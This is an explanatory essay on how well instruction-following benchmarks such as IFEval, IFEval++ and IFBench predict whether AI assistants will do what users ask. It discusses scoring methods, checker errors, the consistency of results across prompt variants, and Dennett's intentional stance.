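# Instruction-following benchmarks as a measure of how predictable AI assistants are

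## What a reader predicts and what a benchmark measures

An instruction-following benchmark tests how often a language model follows the instructions in a prompt. It consists of a fixed set of prompts, each with one or more requirements (such as a length limit or a word to include), and a procedure for deciding whether a response meets them. The result is a percentage, which looks like an answer to the practical question of how often an AI assistant will do what its users tell it to do.

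Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to "cut this email to three sentences and keep the date." Almost anyone can predict that the result should be a three-sentence version of the email that keeps the date and whatever the sender was asking for. They can do this by imagining what a competent colleague would do with the same email and instruction, without knowing how the assistant works. This is the reader's forecast, the prediction that the assistant will do what a reasonable person would do given the same request.

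### The intentional stance

Philosophers have studied this kind of forecast for half a century. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict the moves of a chess computer. One could work from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but the best machines of the day were already too complicated for either. An opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981, reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, 1987), he described how it works. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. With an assistant, most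 of this work is already done, because the reader can take the information from the email and the goal from the instruction.

Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is, in Dennett's words, "perfectly objective", so its success rate can be measured. In 1971 Dennett guessed that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The shortfall allows for people who mishear, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue. An instruction-following score has much the same form, except that it comes from asking one model many questions rather than many people one question.

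The stance also lets us predict kinds of action, but not their details. In Dennett's example, we may well be able to predict that a politician will side with the unions against his own party, but not the exact words of his speech. Similarly, hundreds of versions of the three-sentence email would satisfy the request, and a reader can predict only that the response will be one of them.

People will keep making such forecasts whatever the measurements show. Dennett wrote in 2023 that the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts" (quoted in Crooked Timber, *Counterfeit digital persons*, 2023).

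### From hit rate to score

A little notation helps from here on. It comes from none of the works cited and does only bookkeeping. Let D be the requests that people really make of an assistant, each weighted by how often it occurs. For a request x, let A(x) be the set of responses that a reasonable reader would accept, and let M(x) be the model's response, which may vary from one run to the next. The hit rate of the reader's forecast is then

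H = P( M(x) ∈ A(x) ), with x drawn from D.

Nobody can observe H directly. No one has a full list of D, and A(x) exists only in the judgement of readers. A benchmark puts substitutes in both places. For D it has its own n prompts, x₁ to xₙ. For the reader it has a grading procedure C, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

S = ( C(x₁, M(x₁)) + … + C(xₙ, M(xₙ)) ) / n.

C is usually a checker, a program that decides whether a response meets a constraint. A constraint is one stated requirement on the response, such as "three sentences" or "keep the date". A short program can't check constraints such as "be polite", so for these researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's response.

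Treating S as an estimate of H is an inference, and it can be wrong. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), researchers often naively treat benchmark scores as task performance, whereas psychologists require a set of conditions to be met before they interpret test scores this way.

The prompts are the most obvious source of problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% drew even some of their items at random from a defined space of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were already available. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a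 good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. Instruction-following prompts can be distorted in a similar way, because their writers have good reason to prefer constraints that are easy to check, while an office worker does not.

Statistics can close part of this gap. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, measured across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. But this wider universe is still not D. If nobody asks for emails without commas, a precise estimate of how a model handles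 all possible no-comma requests doesn't help the office worker predict how it will handle hers.

Then there is the checker. Suppose for the moment that the prompts really did come from D. The score would still equal the hit rate only after two corrections:

S = H + (share that the checker passes and a reader would reject) − (share that the checker fails and a reader would accept).

Both kinds of error can easily occur with the email. A program that counts full stops will treat the one in "Dr. Patel" as the end of a sentence and fail a good response. The same program will pass a three-sentence response that includes the date but omits the request to bring the slides. The errors can also cancel out in the score. If a reader would accept 90 of 100 responses, and the checker fails six of those but passes six of the ten bad ones, the score is still 90% even though twelve of the results are wrong.

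A deeper difficulty, which Dennett pointed out, is that language often makes people ask for something more specific than they want. His example is a diner who orders baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" Someone who asks for three sentences may be quite happy with four. A human reader can usually tell, but a checker can only compare the count with the number requested. Strict checkers are still the most common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, while 17.1% used a judge model and 13.0% used human ratings.

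### One constraint or all of them

The email request contains two constraints, and a response can meet one and miss the other. Benchmarks therefore report two percentages. The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints that the model meets, counting each one separately. The all-constraint rate, also called prompt-level accuracy or the hard satisfaction rate, is the share of prompts in which the model meets every constraint. An invented example with three prompts and two models, P and Q, shows how much the two rates can differ.

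| Prompt | Constraints | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten an email | three sentences; keep the date | meets both | meets both |
| Write a packing list | exactly eight items; no brand names | meets both | meets one |
| Draft a letter to a landlord | under 100 words; mention the boiler | meets neither | meets one |
| **Per-constraint rate** | | 4 of 6 = 67% | 4 of 6 = 67% |
| **All-constraint rate** | | 2 of 3 = 67% | 1 of 3 = 33% |

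Models P and Q miss the same number of constraints, but P's misses are all in one prompt and Q's are spread over two, so twice as many of Q's responses miss at least one constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a real benchmark, IFEval, on which GPT-4 met 83.57% of constraints but met every constraint in only 76.89% of prompts.

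The all-constraint rate is closer to H than the per-constraint rate is, because a colleague who keeps the date but sends back nine sentences has not done the job. Multiplying per-constraint rates gives the all-constraint rate only if misses are independent. For a model that meets 90% of constraints on prompts with five each, multiplication gives 0.9⁵, or about 59%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no prompt contains more than one miss, to 90%, if the misses always occur together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns against multiplying the reliabilities of components in a multi-agent system without evidence of conditional independence. It is safer to look for the all-constraint rate itself. A per-constraint rate quoted alone is an upper limit on it when every prompt has the same number of constraints.

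### Predictable and successful

A model may answer the same prompt well one day and badly the next, and a benchmark that runs each prompt once will not reveal this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. To measure consistency, they propose running every task several times, finding the share p of runs that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A model that always succeeds on 80% of the prompts and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. A model with an 80% chance of success on every prompt has the same average accuracy, but its consistency is 0.36.

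Real models differ in this way too. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work by Keller and colleagues, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and more of the variation lay between questions. They were less consistent across repeats of the same question on the other task, which was to judge whether arguments were logically valid.

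How often a system succeeds is therefore separate from how well someone can predict when it will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. Another's depend on fog, and the results of two more depend on both. No simple function of road and weather captures the results of the last two. All else being equal, a passenger should prefer the cars whose failures they can predict.

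The same work defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor in a given family can reach. A system that always succeeds or always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because the same forecast is right every time. A biased coin that lands heads seven times in ten is less predictable, because even the best available forecast, a 70% chance of heads on every toss, has a mean squared error of 0.21.

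The reader's forecast is only one possible predictor, and it is crude because it is always success, whatever the request. If a model always miscounts words, that forecast will be wrong every time, but a colleague who has used the model for a week will expect the miscount. Dennett described how people come to make such predictions: they start by assuming that a system is rational, lower their estimate as they find flaws, and after enough flaws drop the assumption and predict from the design stance. A low benchmark rate is therefore evidence against the reader's forecast, but a better-informed forecast might still do well. The rate also doesn't show what users expect. They may already allow for the miscounting, and researchers have begun to ask them.

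### High rates and beliefs

If the rate is high and the gaps above are small, the forecast is useful in Dennett's fairly strict sense. One can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move. The forecast about the email is useful because few users have any other practical way to tell what the assistant will send back.

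Whether the assistant believes or wants anything is a further question. Dennett set it aside in 1971. He held that calling something an intentional system meant that one can predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that a successful prediction confirmed no particular picture of its design. Ten years later he held that a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and he half-reluctantly admitted that this made him an interpretationist. *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses what interpretationism implies for language models. On this view, beliefs and desires rest on patterns in behaviour and need neither consciousness nor any particular inner mechanism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a more cautious reading of Dennett, on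 which the strategy's usefulness is at least good evidence of real agency, though a model that answers different prompts inconsistently weakens the case. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

An instruction-following score adds little to this dispute, even for someone who accepts Dennett's later view. A script of a few lines can find the sentence with the date, keep two others and delete the rest. It would meet both constraints in the email request nearly every time, but nobody would say it has a belief about the date. The script fails Dennett's "voluminously" condition, which requires that attributing beliefs help predict many different kinds of behaviour.

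Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social-science experiments) and gave a range of models 16 different questions or decisions about each case. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and predicted the remaining answers from that number. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They did much worse for less capable models. Attributing beliefs is therefore useful for predicting the stronger models, at least in decisions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether there is more to having a belief than this usefulness.

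## IFEval and requirements a program can check

IFEval, the source of the GPT-4 figures above, is one of the simplest instruction-following benchmarks and still a standard one. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, released it in November 2023 to grade responses without relying on human or model judgement. Human graders were slow and expensive, judge models could be wrong, and both would have had to decide what counts as "a funny tone". IFEval leaves out such instructions and uses only verifiable constraints, which are those a short program can check.

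### How the researchers wrote the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of constraint. Four set which words the response must include or avoid, and how often a given word or letter should appear. Others set the language, the use of capitals, the closing phrase, or the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Many of the rest are about format, such as bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, or a response in JSON (a data format that programs can read). Zhou and colleagues chose types that they considered "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so a type could qualify even if users rarely ask for it.

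The obvious way to make a prompt is to take a task such as "write an essay" and attach a few constraints. But the constraints may conflict, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit had the same phrasing, a good score might show only that a model can handle that phrasing. The researchers therefore worked in four steps:

1. They generated base prompts, each with one to three randomly chosen constraints at the end.
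2. They gave a language model a few worked examples and had it pick out illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They used a model in the same way to reword the prompts that were left.
4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

This produced 541 prompts, and a few mistakes remained. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which extends IFEval, lists several. One prompt tells the model to use no commas and to repeat a sentence that contains them. Another asks for a tweet with at least four hashtags, but the program meant to count the # signs could count only the letters a to z.

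### What the checkers do

A checker has a rule and some settings. If a prompt asks for at least 400 words, the rule is to count the words and compare the total with a number, and the settings are "at least" and 400. Here are three of the 25 types.

| Constraint | Example from IFEval | The response passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | a blog post about sleeping well, "with at least 400 words" | it has 400 words or more |
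| No commas | a riddle about a mother on a beach | it contains no comma |
| Closing phrase | an article that ends "Is there anything else I can help with?" | its last characters are exactly that phrase |

The checker's settings are separate from the prompt, so the two can disagree. Dong and colleagues found a prompt that required the letter o at least six times, but its checker was set to require fewer than six, so a model that followed the prompt would fail.

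The checkers also don't test whether a response does the task. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of "less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. But the checker tests only the word limit, so a wrong name, location and year would have passed too, and so would a polite refusal to answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their extension grades the task. They find this acceptable because a model can't follow the whole prompt without meeting its constraints. That's true, but it makes the score at best an upper limit on the share of responses a reader would accept. Even with perfect checkers and a reader who insists on every constraint, that share could be well below the score.

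### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring applies each rule to the response exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this fails some good responses. In their example, the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it like this:

`P.S. **I do like the cake**`

The double asterisks are Markdown formatting, and many chat windows show the text between them in bold. The person who asked for the email sees the right closing line with five words in bold, and would almost certainly accept it. The strict checker compares characters, and it fails the response because there is an asterisk where the letter I should be.

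Loose scoring fixes this by also checking edited versions of the response. There are three possible edits:

- remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text;
- remove the first line, in case it is an opener such as "Sure, here it is:";
- remove the last line, in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

The program can make or skip each edit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the unedited original. If r is the response, T₁(r) to T₈(r) are the eight versions, and C is again 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

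strict score = C(r)

loose score = the largest of C(T₁(r)), …, C(T₈(r)).

A response passes loose scoring if any of its eight versions passes. The cake email passes once the asterisks are removed. Because the original is one of the eight, any response that passes strict scoring also passes loose scoring.

The edits also let some bad responses through. Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 150 words and the model writes three paragraphs of 60 words each. The program counts a paragraph without line breaks as one line, so removing the first line leaves 120 words, and the 180-word response passes. Several IFEval prompts say that no other words should follow a closing phrase, but a response that adds "Hope it helps." on a new line will pass because one of the edits deletes that line. Zhou and colleagues warn about the error with word limits and recommend loose scoring only as a complement to strict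 scoring.

In 2023 the choice between strict and loose scoring made a modest difference. GPT-4 met every constraint in 416 of the 541 prompts under strict scoring and 429 under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so in 233 and 254. One can't tell from the totals how many of the 13 additional GPT-4 responses that passed under loose scoring resembled the cake email and how many were just too long.

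### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The GPT-4 rates in the previous section were strict scores, as are the rates here. PaLM 2 S had a per-constraint rate of 55.8% and an all-constraint rate of 43.1%, though Zhou and colleagues caution against comparing the two models directly because they differ so much in size. Two years later, after correcting the faulty prompts, Dong and colleagues measured an all-constraint rate of 95.9% for GPT-5, which failed about 22 prompts compared with GPT-4's 125.

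Scores since then have hardly moved, because there is little room left. LLM Reference's *IFEval* is a leaderboard that draws many of its figures from model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. In November 2026 it listed these three developers' own figures, shown here with the earlier results:

| Model | Year | IFEval score | Which rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | 2023 | 43.1% | all-constraint, strict |
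| GPT-4 | 2023 | 76.9% | all-constraint, strict |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 95.9% | all-constraint, strict |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 2026 | 92.4% | unspecified |
| Sarvam-105B-1711 (Sarvam.ai) | 2026 | 96.5% | all-constraint, strict, average of four runs |
| LFM3-1.7B (Liquid AI) | 2026 | 96.7% | unspecified |

A model no longer needs to be large to get a near-perfect IFEval score, and such a score is weak evidence that the model is good at anything else. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), while LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that a compressed version of LFM3-1.7B fits in about 1 GB.

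The unspecified scores may not be all-constraint rates. Liquid AI wrote on Ollama, a site that distributes open models, that the IFEval score of its earlier model LFM2.5-1.2B was an average of four rates: all-constraint and per-constraint, each under strict and loose scoring. The same average would have given GPT-4 81.3% in 2023 instead of 76.9%, and PaLM 2 S 51.2% instead of 43.1%. If Liquid AI scored LFM3-1.7B this way too, its strict all-constraint rate is probably somewhat below 96.7%. The strict all-constraint rate is the one to look for, and Dong and colleagues used it, following the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.

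Even when two scores measure the same thing, a one-point gap between them means little. If we treat the 541 prompts as a random sample of similar prompts, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points (at 95% confidence). The scores of GPT-5 and Sarvam-105B-1711 differ by well under that.

### How natural the prompts are

Some of the prompts could easily have come from real users. One asks for a short blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 300 words, and another asks for a description of what psychologists do in 100 to 120 words. In a third, the user's best friend has just drowned, and the prompt asks for condolences that avoid the words "died" and "drowned".

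Others are much stranger. One prompt asks who built an ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, though the full list of prompts gives the limit as 150. Neither limit makes much sense, since the sample response takes about ten words. Another prompt asks for more professional ways to offer help with some graphs, and requires that the letter q appear fewer than five times. A third asks for a formal story about a brown dog and a black cat in which the word "flesh" appears fewer than three times.

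If a response would almost certainly meet such a constraint even with it deleted from the prompt, a pass is no evidence that the model followed the instruction. This is true of the ice-rink, graph and dog prompts, and prompts like them raise the score.

IFEval also includes prompts that are harder than anything an office worker is likely to ask for. Examples include a cover letter for a technology company that uses the word "the" no more than once, and a research proposal of at least 250 words with no commas and no letter c. A competent colleague might fail these too, so a failure is only weak evidence that the assistant is unpredictable, but it still lowers the score.

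Other constraints seem to exist mainly to make checking easier. Many people want two versions of a cover letter, but few would ask for six asterisks between them. The asterisks let a program find where one version ends and the next begins. Putting a title in double angle brackets likewise lets a program find the title. A software developer who feeds a model's output into another program could reasonably ask for such markers, so results on these constraints may be more useful to developers than to people writing letters.

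It's hard to tell whether the easy prompts or the hard ones affect the total more, so I wouldn't adjust a score for them. Zhou and colleagues planned to make the prompts and constraints more like real-world uses.

### What to expect from a model that scores 96%

If a model has a strict all-constraint rate of 96%, a user can reasonably expect it to meet short, explicit requirements that a program could check, up to about three per request. If she sends 25 requests like IFEval's, she should expect one response, on average, to miss at least one requirement. She should be less confident if her wording differs even slightly from the benchmark's, or if the developer trained the model on IFEval's types of constraint and hers is of another type.

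The average also conceals large differences between the 25 types. Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, on IFEval's prompts and close variants of them. These are some of the averages, with GPT-5's results alongside:

| Constraint | Average of six models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No commas | 97.9% | 99.3% |
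| Number of words | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Number of sentences | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| English, all in capitals | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| How often a letter appears | 74.2% | 97.0% |

Most people would find counting letters tedious and writing in capitals very easy, so anyone who predicted GPT-5's results by imagining a person would wrongly expect it to do better at capitals than at counting letters. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have not learned well enough which tokens (the chunks of text they read and write) contain lowercase letters. Some of the failures may also come from the checker. The constraint requires English as well as capitals, and a program that guesses the language of a text could easily do worse when the text is all in capitals.

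In the table, the constraint closest to the previous section's three-sentence email is the number of sentences, which GPT-5 met 97.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 75.6%. It still differs from the email's requirement, because IFEval's sentence limits take the form "at least", "around" or "at most", and the email needed exactly three. A keyword checker could test for the date, but one looking for "14 March" would fail a response that said "March 14".

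## IFEval++ and close variants of one request

IFEval tests each request in one wording, with one set of numbers. But a user who has seen an assistant keep a blog post under 600 words will expect it to keep one under 610, because any person who could do the first could do the second. Dong and colleagues set out to test this expectation, and corrected IFEval's faulty prompts as part of the project.

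The researchers first tested word limits by turning 48 IFEval prompts that set a length into templates, with one blank for "at least", "at most" or "around" and another for the number. Combining each phrase with the 76 multiples of ten from 50 to 800 gave 48 × 3 × 76 = 10,944 prompts. Whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, passed a prompt had little to do with whether it passed similar ones. It did worst with "around", but even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Qwen3-32B, four times the size, was also unstable.

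The 610-word failures are strange because any post that satisfies "at most 600" also satisfies "at most 610". The model's response to the first prompt was therefore already an acceptable response to the second, but changing the number led it to write a different post that was too long.

### How the researchers made the variants

Dong and colleagues call close variants of one request "cousin prompts". Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 sets of ten prompts. Each set contains one IFEval prompt and nine cousins. Three cousins rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless requirement, and three change a setting. Here is one example of each.

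| Version | Prompt | The response passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a blog post about sleeping well, "with at least 400 words" | it has 400 words or more |
| Rephrased | a "blog-style article" on the same subject, at least 400 words long | it has 400 words or more |
| Extra requirement | the original, plus plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | it has 400 words or more |
| Changed setting | the original, but "with around 450 words" | it has about 450 words |

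The checker doesn't test for the extra requirement, so a response with no blank lines can still pass. Some constraints, such as JSON output, have no setting to change, so the researchers kept those constraints and changed the task.

A language model wrote the cousin prompts and could easily have added mistakes like those in IFEval, so GPT-5-mini inspected every prompt alongside its grading code. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 errors that the researchers planted to test it. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so a few faulty prompts have probably survived. At most 21.6% of the sets can contain an impossible prompt, because GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in the other 78.4%.

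### Ten variants and ten repeats

The main score is reliable@10. For a set of k prompts,

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 if it fails any of them.

The benchmark averages this over the 541 sets, and reliable@1 is IFEval's strict all-constraint rate. The choice of ten is arbitrary. In a test that used only rephrasings, scores kept falling as more were added, until k was about 16. A reliable@10 of 78% therefore applies only to this collection of variants, and a larger or more unusual collection would give a lower figure.

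Models normally choose each token partly at random, so running one prompt ten times measures the variation this randomness causes. For reliable@10, the researchers by default had each model output its most probable token at every step. This removes the random variation, so differences within a set come from the prompts. They also ran four open models ten times on each original prompt with random token choice.

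| Model | Passes the original | Passes all ten runs of the original | Passes all ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

All four models' scores fell more because of changes in the prompt than because of chance. People who use a chat assistant usually face both at once, so the assistant could be less consistent in practice than the figures in either column.

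### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models and presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Each of the three middle columns below covers the original prompt and its three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original | With rephrasings | With extra requirements | With changed settings | All ten | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
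| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Rephrasing hurt performance the least, probably because it doesn't change what the model has to write, whereas an extra requirement or a new number does.

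The relative drop is the share of a model's IFEval passes for which it failed at least one cousin prompt, because a model can only pass all ten prompts if it passes the original. GPT-5 passed 519 of the originals and failed at least one cousin for about 95 of them, or 18.3%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, the share was more than half.

A high IFEval score didn't guarantee a high rank on IFEval++. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10, and the researchers take this as evidence that consistency is separate from accuracy. I would put less weight on the ranks, because the open models in second to eighth place are only 2.2 percentage points apart, and with 541 sets each score has a margin of error of about four points. Still, Gemma-3-27B lost 27.0% of its passes while Qwen3-8B lost 32.9%, even though Qwen3-8B had the higher IFEval score.

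The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, also affects scores. Dong and colleagues tried six settings, three of which gave the model a persona. Some personas lowered reliable@10 by as much as 8.2%. One of them clearly lowered Qwen3-8B's score but made little or no difference to Llama-3.3-70B's. Telling the models to follow instructions well didn't help.

### Failures cluster on certain requests

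Suppose a model had a 95.9% chance of passing each version of a request, and passing one version had no bearing on the others. It would pass all ten with probability

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

If GPT-5's failures were independent, it would pass every version in about 356 of the 541 sets, or 66%. It passed about 424, so its failures must cluster, with several versions of some requests failing and every version of most others passing. This calculation assumes that GPT-5 does as well on the cousins as on the originals. If the cousins are harder, the figure under independence would be below 66% and the clustering would be stronger.

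GPT-5's averages by constraint type, most of which were given earlier, cover all ten versions, so that assumption is unnecessary. The independent figures below are calculated from these averages.

| Constraint | Average over the ten versions | All ten, if independent | All ten, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all in capitals | 80.4% | 11% | 44.0% |
| JSON format | 88.8% | 30% | 52.9% |
| Number of words | 96.0% | 66% | 88.0% |
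| Number of sentences | 97.7% | 79% | 84.8% |
| No commas | 99.3% | 93% | 92.9% |

GPT-5's few comma failures are spread across the sets about as widely as expected by chance. Its word-count failures all fall in 12% of the sets, which average more than three failures each.

Some of the clustering may come from the benchmark. There are only 17 JSON sets, and six models from five developers each passed between 9 and 11 of them. Such different models would not usually score so similarly, so a few sets may have a faulty prompt or an overly strict checker. Alternatively, those requests may be hard for every model.

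An assistant whose failures cluster is easier to plan around, like the self-driving cars with predictable failures. When GPT-5 had passed an original prompt, it also passed a given cousin about 97% or 98% of the time, whichever way the cousin differed, while Qwen3-0.6B did so only about 80% of the time. So an office worker who has seen GPT-5 meet a word limit can change the number and expect it to meet the new limit, with perhaps a 2% or 3% chance of failure. The 18.3% drop matters more to a company that runs one template with many different settings, or whose staff word the same request differently.

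Clustering also makes rewording a failed request less likely to help than the average pass rate suggests, though rewording is often worth trying. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from six benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model got wrong in their standard wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording, but only 28% right in most of the other wordings. It also got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of the questions it had originally got right.

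### Three attempts at a remedy

Inconsistency would be easier to live with if users were warned when a request was likely to fail. Dong and colleagues looked for such a warning in two small models, using 600 prompts that each model had followed and 600 that it had not. They measured how often each method rated a followed prompt above a failed one, where guessing gives 50%. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9, scored 55% and 52%. A measure of how familiar the prompt's text was to the model did no better. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 76% for both, so the activations contain some information about whether the model will succeed, which its stated confidence hardly reflects. The researchers still considered the classifier far from reliable.

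The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instruction-following examples, which made it slightly worse. Training it on more cousin prompts, with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the checker, raised its reliable@10 from about 35% to more than 45%. But these cousins came from the same 541 IFEval prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The model may have learned to handle those requests in particular, so the gain may not carry over to a user's own requests.

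The most effective remedy was to generate several responses to each prompt and keep one that passes. With three tries per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the main test at 71.0%. Gains levelled off at around 12 tries. These results assume a program that always identifies a good response, which is realistic for a word limit but not for "be polite". Giving models more time to reason also usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse.

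### Humanity's First Exam

The models in IFEval++ date from 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 newer models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Of its 544 prompts, 52 test instruction following by setting strict rules about format or what to leave out. The rest test question answering.

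The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. Under the strictest scoring, a family counts only if the model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. This score combines variation between variants and variation between tries, which Dong and colleagues measured separately. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their strict scores were lower because they were inconsistent.

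Failures cluster here too. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure. If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, sixteen answers would all be right only about 70% of the time.

These rates probably understate how well the models do on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to a person. Most of the exam also depends on images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images, and 73% of the wrong answers come from errors of visual perception, which are unlikely to affect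 a text request such as shortening an email.

The exam compares models with people, whereas Dong and colleagues compared models only with one another. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the starting questions, below the best models' single-attempt scores. At that rate, 16 independent answers would all be right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes presumably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but a reasonable person would still often get at least one of the 16 wrong.

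## IFBench and requirements the models had not been trained on

IFEval's 25 types of constraint have been public since 2023, so developers can train their models on them, but users may well have other types of requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test models on 58 new types of verifiable constraint. Leading models of the time scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench.

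### The new constraints

Some of the constraints came from people who told the researchers what they had tried with language models. The researchers wrote the rest to test skills such as counting and copying, and kept only those that a short program could easily check. They added most of the constraints to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Eleven constraints have their own task, such as listing the start dates of Napoleon's battles. Human annotators removed prompts that didn't make sense with their constraints, which left 300.

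Many of the new constraints resemble IFEval's but demand more:

| Subject | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Length | at least 400 words | each sentence longer than the last by a set number of words |
| Keywords | include a given word | make it a particular word of a particular sentence |
| Language | write in a given language | make every Nth word French |
| Punctuation | no commas | every standard mark, including the interrobang (?!) |

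The number of constraints per prompt can't explain why models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval, because IFBench's prompts have fewer on average. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 44 of IFBench's 300 prompts have two constraints and the rest have one, whereas 236 of IFEval's 541 prompts have two or three.

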